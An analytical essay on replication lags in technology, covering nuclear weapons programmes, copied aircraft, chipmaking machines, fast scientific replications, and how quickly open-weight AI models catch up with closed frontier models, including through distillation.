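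Iraq is his main example. It spent about $1 billion over ten years and bought equipment from companies in many Western countries, but by the 1991 Gulf War it had made no weapons-grade uranium. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the programme, asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how soon a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, could be running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. He was given 45 days, and in the rush an expensive part cracked on its first test. Libya did even worse, and after it gave up its project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment it had bought still in packing crates.

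A shortage of money does not explain the failures. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, calculated that countries that built the bomb had an average income per person of $3,773 when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. China was poor and in turmoil but succeeded in nine years. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from Mao Zedong's campaigns and finished the bomb two years before the Cultural Revolution began.

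Hymans doubts that the main cause of the slowdown was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, because inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s and the slowdown had started about twenty years earlier. Outside pressure may still have contributed. Every programme since China's has been covert, and buying equipment through intermediaries and hiding whole factories must slow a programme down even when nobody is caught. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 may also have pushed Iraq towards a harder way of getting its nuclear material, although Hymans thinks the attack made the scientists more determined.

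It is also hard to separate bad management from missing know-how. MacKenzie attributes much of Iraq's trouble to a lack of skilled people, and an inexperienced team can fail in much the same way as a badly led one. Hymans acknowledges that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure precisely, so there is some risk of judging a project's management by its result. The states that tried after 1970 were also not a fair sample of those that could have, because the countries that might have been quickest, such as West Germany and Japan, never launched a project of this kind.

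Successful states usually trained their own people. Carrigan found that they almost never recruited foreigners for important work but often sent scientists to foreign laboratories early on, usually as part of a civilian energy programme. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A team without such training can still learn by trial and error. Iranian centrifuges kept failing until engineers discovered that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving enough sweat to unbalance the fast-spinning machines. Carrigan thinks the mistake probably delayed them by weeks.

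Of the 16 early and late projects with a known outcome, ten succeeded, and of the six that failed, only Iraq's had made much progress before it stopped. North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely fizzled and its second did not work properly either, but its sixth, in 2017, was many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. This record fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that each state has to redo much of the work, but it gives little reason to hope that the need to redo work will stop a competent state that keeps trying.

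### A bomber, a fighter and a chipmaking machine

Nuclear projects are unusually secretive and unusually dependent on rare material. Other strategic technologies show whether a state can copy a complicated machine when it has the machine itself or most of the information about it.

The Soviet Union had actual aircraft to copy when it set out to reproduce the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. Three B-29s landed in the Soviet far east in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, kept one for reference and used the third for flight tests. American sheet metal was made in fractions of an inch, in thicknesses that Soviet mills did not produce, so the engineers had to recalculate the thickness of many parts. They also used Soviet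 engines and guns.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after it was ordered and less than five years after the first B-29 flew. Boeing had taken about two years from the prototype order to the first flight, so having a finished example did not make the Soviet engineers much faster. It did let a country with little experience of such aircraft build one as quickly as the Americans had, with few false starts. But by the end of 1947 the United States was flying the B-47, a jet bomber that made the B-29's design dated.

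Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that this sort of copying has become much harder. Modern weapons have far more components, which interact in ways that designers cannot fully predict, and the knowledge of how to make them work is spread across large organisations. A state therefore learns less from stolen files and captured parts than it once did. They compare China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, with Imperial Germany's attempt to match Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*. Germany commissioned its first modern battleship less than three years after the *Dreadnought* entered service.

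The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's rival fighter, the J-20, followed in 2017. Chinese hackers had spent years stealing data on American aircraft, and China had been developing its own high-performance fighter engine since the 1980s, but the J-20 still relied on Russian engines. Engines are hard to copy because someone can measure the shape of a turbine blade without learning how to cast the metal so that it survives the heat for thousands of hours.

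Part of the difference between Germany and China may be due to absorptive capacity rather than to the complexity of the weapons. Germany in 1906 had one of the world's strongest steel and engineering industries, whereas China started its programmes far behind the United States. China has also made progress since the Gillis' article appeared, and by 2021 it was flying J-20s with Chinese engines. Its lag in stealth fighters was about 12 years, which was longer than the Soviet lag in bombers but not permanent.

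China now faces a similar problem with the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, including the most advanced AI chips. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and ordinary lenses absorb, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and the Dutch government has not let it export any to China. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines didn't reach the market in volume until 2019.

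In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had helped build it by reverse-engineering the company's technology, and the project used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

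The lag between the two prototypes was about 24 years, though China did not try seriously for most of that time. If the project meets either date, it will have gone from prototype to working chips in three to five years, compared with ASML's 18 years from prototype to volume production. Making a working chip is much easier than building a machine that prints wafers cheaply around the clock, so the true time saved would be smaller than the difference between those figures. The Chinese prototype's main weakness was reportedly its optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which spent decades learning to polish them, so engineers who had worked only at ASML could not have brought that skill with them.

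## How much does it help to know that a thing can be done?

The engineers in Shenzhen knew from the start that an EUV machine could work, an advantage ASML never had. ASML spent most of two decades unsure whether it could build one that chipmakers would use, and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon gave up trying.

A rival can learn that a thing is possible from a success it cannot inspect, and the people who control its budget learn that money spent on the goal need not be wasted. The rival may also learn roughly which approach worked, since a single word in a press conference can reveal it. The Smyth Report was an unusually detailed hint of this kind, and it let Soviet scientists pursue fewer approaches than the Americans had.

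### A search with and without a hint

Suppose there are 20 ways a technology might be built, only one of them works, and testing each takes a year and $10 million. A team that tests them one at a time in random order will on average need (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 tests. With m candidates left, the formula is:

average number of tests = (m + 1) / 2

If a rival learns enough to rule out 16 of the 20, it needs only 2.5 tests on average. The table also includes four years of development after the search, about as long as BASF needed for ammonia.

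| Candidates left | Average search | Search plus development |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 years | 14.5 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 5 years |

Even a perfect hint does not shorten the four years of development. A rival that can afford to test all 20 candidates at once would save no time with the hint, but it would save $160 million by dropping 16 of them.

Knowing only that the goal is reachable can determine whether a rival searches at all, even though it rules out none of the candidates. Suppose the technology would be worth $300 million to the rival, who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 approaches works. The search then has an expected value of $60 million and an expected cost of $181 million, because the rival will probably test everything and find nothing. Once someone else has succeeded, the same search is worth $300 million and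 costs $105 million on average.

Knowing that a thing can be done also helps a team persist. A team that sees even odds that one of its 20 candidates works should lower its estimate to one in three after ten fail, and might reasonably stop. If it knows that one of the 20 works, it has no reason to give up after ten failures.

Knowing that a thing can be done helps a team only if it believes the news. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian sapphire results for years. Belief is not enough either, since the laboratories that failed to build a TEA laser from papers knew that other people had one.

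### Superconductors, 1986–87

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1973 the highest such temperature known was about 23 kelvin, or −250 °C. In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic made of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. Their paper, *Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba–La–Cu–O System*, came out that September. By November a group at the University of Tokyo had confirmed the result. In early December the group presented the finding at a conference in Boston, where Paul Chu of the University of Houston reported that his group had reproduced it too. The first confirmation came about ten months after Bednorz and Müller saw the effect, but only about two months after their paper appeared.

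These groups had the recipe, but the announcement of the next discovery was closer to a bare hint. In late January 1987 Chu's group and Maw-Kuen Wu's at the University of Alabama in Huntsville found a related ceramic that became superconducting at 93 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. On 16 February Chu announced the temperature but not the ingredients. Before the end of the month a group in Beijing announced its own superconductor above 90 kelvin and named its elements as yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, the same as Chu's.

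Chu's announcement may have contributed little to this. He had found in December that squeezing the first ceramic raised its superconducting temperature. Replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom, such as yttrium, squeezes the material from inside, and several groups were already trying substitutes. By 18 March so many groups had results that a special session of the American Physical Society in New York ran until after three in the morning.

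### CRISPR, 2012–13

CRISPR is a defence system that bacteria use against viruses. One of its proteins, Cas9, cuts DNA wherever the sequence matches a short piece of guide RNA. On 28 June 2012 Jinek, Chylinski and colleagues, from the laboratories of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, reported in *A Programmable Dual-RNA–Guided DNA Endonuclease in Adaptive Bacterial Immunity* that they could make Cas9 cut a sequence of their choice in a test tube. Human cells pack their DNA tightly inside a nucleus, and it was unclear whether a bacterial protein would work there.

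On 3 January 2013, two groups, led by Feng Zhang at the Broad Institute and George Church at Harvard, reported editing human cells with CRISPR-Cas9. Doudna's group and one led by Jin-Soo Kim in Seoul reported the same on 29 January. Seven months after the test-tube result, four groups had therefore edited human cells, and Zhang's had submitted its paper only 14 weeks after that result.

Strictly speaking, these groups extended a result rather than replicating it, and some already had work under way. Zhang had been working on CRISPR since 2011, so his starting time in the replication lag formula was before the event he appeared to follow.

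In both cases, many groups could test the idea quickly. To make and test a superconducting pellet, a chemist ground powders together, baked them in an ordinary furnace and measured the resistance, all within a few days. Biologists could order the DNA they needed for CRISPR and test it on human cells that laboratories everywhere already grew. Many groups already had the right training, including biologists who had edited genes with older and clumsier proteins, and they could tell fairly easily whether an attempt had worked. Trials were therefore short, and dozens of laboratories ran them at the same time. Because it took little routine work to get from the idea to a working example, hearing of the idea helped a great deal. It helps much less with an atomic bomb, because a state that knows the approach still has to build the plants.

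Turning either result into a product took much longer. The new ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, and no regulator approved a CRISPR medicine until November 2023.

### A faster way to multiply matrices

Mathematics involves even less routine effort, because a proof doesn't have to be manufactured. One of the best-known open problems in computing theory concerned the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^ω operations when n is very large. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered this to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2026 the best known exponent was 2.3712. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

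Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists several outside researchers who soon re-proved or extended the result. Rafael Pass was among the quickest, and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) dates the first version of his proof to 20 October, 18 days after OpenAI's. Two days later, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) followed with *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, which proves the result for every field (a type of number system), whereas OpenAI had covered only the complex numbers. It also proves that OpenAI's ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* appeared on 27 October, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published a simplified proof, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix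 multiplication*, on 9 November.

Some of this work went well beyond checking. OpenAI had shown that fast methods must exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one, starting from a single lemma in OpenAI's paper that gets three polynomial products out of one multiplication. He generalised it to get c + 2 products, one of them only in part, out of c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. By repeating the trick he could reach any exponent above

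(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c. Their ratio approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 9/4.

All these researchers had access to OpenAI's full argument, so their 18 to 38 days show how fast specialists can rework a published proof, but not how well they would have done if OpenAI had announced only the number.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

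A month earlier, a different mathematical result had started an argument about how much a rumour helps. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up this method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the pair had obtained a blowup on 15 August for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. They too used a smooth outside force, building on ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else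 working that way. He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on them, but that he does not know whether it used his data and is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies seeing the pair's work before they made it public. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved. The rumour and a jump in the performance of a new internal model encouraged them to set AI agents to work on all the open Clay problems, with separate groups trying to prove and to disprove that flows stay smooth. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler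 solution. They had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told Wired that the company had not given its models the pair's prompt or proofs, according to Live Science.

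Buckmaster says the hint included a method that hardly anyone was using, while OpenAI says it was only a rumour that someone had succeeded. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes and learned only afterwards that their result was for Euler. If OpenAI's account is right, a mistaken rumour helped to start a successful search, although the company might have tried anyway because it had a new model.

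OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what a better hint would have saved. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models write) on all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Knowing from the start which problem would be solved could have saved up to 57 per cent of the tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the saving would be up to $8.5 million. The share of time saved would have been smaller, since the groups worked in parallel.

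Willison compares the episode to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it, because they can set agents to look. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, concluded that if a rumour can set off such an effort, researchers have a reason to stop telling each other about promising ideas.

### Would the follower have got there anyway?

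Knowing that a thing can be done may help quick followers less than the dates suggest, because people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including the calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), reported on 264, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. He argued that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by rivals if they had not stopped work when they heard the news.

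Such lists do not show how common simultaneous discovery is, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries that had no rival. They also depend on how alike two results must be to count as the same. But simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose ten groups work on a problem independently, and each is equally likely to finish at any moment in the next five years. On average, the second will finish 5/11 of a year, or about five and a half months, after the first. With only two groups, the average gap is 20 months. So because many trained laboratories could copy a superconductor quickly, it was also likely that several would find one at about the same time without copying. A shared starting point has a similar effect. OpenAI says its agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so they might have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas without any hint about Buckmaster's work.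 The quick copying of OpenAI's reasoning models raises the same difficulty.

Dated records are the most obvious way to tell whether news of a success helped a follower. If the follower's notebooks, purchases or computer logs show steady progress before the news, it probably added little. If the follower started work a week after the news, or switched approaches then, it probably mattered. Both sides had to produce this sort of evidence in the long American patent dispute over CRISPR.

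Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence that one group influenced another. The manuscript that Chu's group submitted in February 1987 had the symbol for ytterbium, Yb, instead of Y for yttrium. Chu blamed a typing error and corrected it before publication, but word had already leaked, and some laboratories had tried ytterbium. A group that did so because of the rumour was not working in isolation.

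AI agents also make it possible to run the experiment directly. A laboratory could give many groups of agents running the same model the same problem and budget, telling some groups nothing, others that the problem has been solved, and the rest which method worked. Comparing the groups' success rates and token use would show how much each hint helped. The model must not have seen the solution in training, so the experiment would have to use results that are unpublished or newer than the model's training data.

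## How quickly have leading AI models been matched?

Outsiders rarely learn when an AI company worked out a method, but they can test the models it releases. Researchers can therefore measure how long another developer's model takes to match a score that a leading model reached first. By most such measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 were two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because the tests differ and researchers define "behind" in different ways.

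### From a test score to a lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple way to find a follower's lag is to take its score and look for the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as high:

lag = follower's release date − date a leading model first reached that score

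Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. The best closed model before it, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.2. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind the closed models.

This means that the closed frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level five months earlier, not that Kimi had matched Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher. Measuring how long a particular leading model stayed ahead gives a different answer. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and no open-weight model in Epoch's table reached that score until Kimi K2.6, more than eight months later. (GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, had missed it by 0.06 points two weeks before.) This second method comes closer to measuring a replication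 lag, but nobody can apply it to today's best model until a follower matches that model, so most published estimates use the first.

A lag also grows every day until a better follower appears. Kimi K2.6 was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in the table on 28 May, and by then the lag had grown from five months to more than six. Epoch accounts for this by averaging the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months.

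That average depends on a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimates all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead of the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average would be six months.

The leniency is understandable because the scores are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a span of about 11 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that span represents about nine months of progress. Comparisons between two models are more precise than the range suggests, since some errors affect both. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months at the same rate, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

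In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the average lag since January 2023 was three months. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the two rules, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI published GPT-3, the first language model of its size, in May 2020. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a larger one in October 2021, and Google's sister company DeepMind followed in December. Meta's OPT-175B, whose weights researchers could download, came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Epoch's table has no scores for these models, so the dates show when other groups trained models on GPT-3's scale, not whether those models performed as well.

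The next table, based on later models' scores, lists for each leading model the first model from another company and the first open-weight model to score at least as high.

| Leading model | First match by another company | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 11 months | Llama 3.1-405B, 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |
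| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 months | Qwen3-235B, 7 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3 months | Kimi K2.6, 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, under 1 month | None by 28 May 2026 |

OpenAI's o1 models were the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 scored higher than the preview version of o1 but three points lower than the full version, so it matched o1 in four months only if the preview counts as o1.

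The shortest lags in the table say little about how long copying takes. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI must have been working on it long before it saw Google's model. The American and Soviet space programmes finished within months of each other for the same reason. DeepSeek may have had a head start too. By the middle of 2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

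Cloutier and colleagues argue that in each new era of AI, open-weight models take about half as long to catch up as they did in the era before. They divided AI's history into three eras and tested models from each on benchmarks that mattered at the time. Open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1, counting from the preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that opened the era of AI agents.

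The halving is based on only three cases and depends on which model represents each era. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. On another set of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The lag is clearly shorter than it was for GPT-4, but it may not have kept shrinking since early 2025.

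### One model with five different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it in five fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A third estimate, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

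| Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection, as read by CAISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| Five fields combined (CAISI) | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

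CAISI borrowed its method from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so its odds were more than 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

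DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on some well-known public tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 96. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent, and on abstract puzzles from a largely private collection they were 46 and 79. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

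The 17 benchmarks mentioned above show the same pattern. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions or close imitations of them, which raises its score more than it improves its other work. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private tests. Private benchmarks also often test different skills, which may be another reason.

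### Hacking skills and other fields

Governments closely follow how long other models take to match the leading ones at hacking, because defenders can use that time to prepare. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor how they use the model or withdraw it.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also ran them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it did about as well as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

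AISI warned that this narrowing might not continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking skill that AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models. By October the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind in hacking skill. Epoch uses its own index, so its figure does not prove that the lag had grown since AISI's tests.

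Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of agent benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. In hacking, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, a model is given a flaw in the Chrome browser's code and tries to turn it into a working attack. The best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

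The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Doing so would require finding an older closed model with similar scores, and a model that is good at some hacking tasks and poor at others may have no close equivalent.

Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by about seven months in a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In Epoch AI's tests of this skill, the top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

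Some estimates compare countries rather than types of model. Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research firm, put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The gap was 9 per cent in May and averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Converting these percentages into months would require knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising. More recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

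### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can shorten its lag by distillation, which means training its own model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). The usual procedure is:

1. Start with a model that already handles language well, either the developer's own or an open-weight one.
2. Collect prompts that exercise the skill to be copied, such as difficult mathematics or repairing software.
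3. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if the service shows it.
4. Throw out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
5. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

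Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's next token, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.9 adds only 0.11. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to produce the same text as the teacher.

DeepSeek openly trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own model, R1, and published these smaller models alongside R1.

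A million answers from the teacher model, at 5,000 tokens each, come to 5 billion tokens. They would cost about $250,000 at roughly $50 per million tokens, the price implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes search. That is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. But the answers show only how the teacher behaves and do not include its weights, its training data or the methods behind them, so distillation may help a follower catch up without teaching it how to build something better. An outsider also cannot start until it has access to the teacher, so it cannot copy an unreleased model this way.

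Copying a rival's closed model without permission, which is not what DeepSeek did with R1, has become part of a wider dispute between the United States and China. A DW report on Kimi K3 and China's progress mentions accusations of intellectual property theft. By November 2026, Ahmed was listing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation. The teacher model's owner can see which prompts a customer sent but not what the customer did with the answers, and a customer using many accounts may look like many customers. The student model's developer knows, but may have good reasons not to say. Similar phrasing in two models is weak evidence of distillation, because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text and a developer may train on it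 without meaning to copy anyone.

Even a complete record of the prompts would not show how much they had helped, because a follower also reads papers, hires people and does its own research. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) concludes that the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its job. The GLM series goes back to March 2021, well before ChatGPT, so Z.ai has had years to build the expertise needed to absorb outside knowledge. A fair test would train two copies of the same model in the same way, except that only one would learn from the teacher's answers, and then measure how much computation the other needed to catch up.

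### Do the estimates make the lag look too short or too long?

Besides tuning to public tests, unreleased models can make the lag look too short. Leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, for safety or commercial reasons, and even a model they do release may have been finished for months. Cloutier and colleagues put the wait at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days for Claude Fable 5 if its training ended in mid-February 2026. The lag between finished models is:

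release lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

Suppose a follower releases a matching model 153 days after the leader, as in the Kimi K2.6 example. If the leader had waited 114 days before releasing its model and the follower had waited 30, the follower was really 237 days behind, or nearly eight months.

Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. People who test an open-weight model through an outside hosting company may also get a badly configured copy. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it had set up itself.

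A developer can also lag because it lacks computing power rather than knowledge. It may know how to train a better model but be unable to buy enough advanced chips to do so. Export controls on those chips could therefore lengthen the lag even if every method were public.

Epoch's estimates suggest that some followers train their models with much less computation than the leaders. Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower, with about 9 per cent of the training computation that Epoch estimates for GPT-5 (a figure Epoch labels speculative). If computation were the only cost, the imitation cost ratio would be below 0.1, compared with Mansfield's average of 0.65. But that ratio leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed experiments, and Moonshot also benefited from what the whole field had learned in the meantime. Followers don't always use less computation.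 Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, with nearly twice as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

A model that trails in ability may still be cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, AISI found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. CAISI found a smaller price gap, perhaps because it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

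A model can lag behind the leaders and still be good enough for some purposes. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

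## What separates a published AI method from a working frontier model?

The core idea behind today's leading language models has been public since 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network in which each token can draw information directly from earlier ones. Its basic structure has changed little since, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, which trains open models. A competent programmer can write a small transformer in a few hundred lines of code. A frontier model also takes money for chips, some later ideas and a lot of routine work, much of which never appears in a paper.

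That effort has roughly six steps. The table shows what developers of open-weight models tend to disclose about each. Owners of closed models usually disclose less, while a few projects, such as Olmo, release nearly everything.

| Step | Often published | Usually kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering data | Broad sources and filtering methods | The data itself and the exact proportions |
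| Small-scale experiments | The settings that won | Most of the settings that lost |
| Software for thousands of chips | General-purpose training programs | In-house changes and tuning |
| Keeping the run going | Summary counts of failures | Day-to-day logs |
| Further training on tasks and feedback | Methods and number of rounds | Prompts, human ratings and practice tasks |
| Testing | Scores on public benchmarks | Private tests and versions that did badly |

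### Data and small experiments

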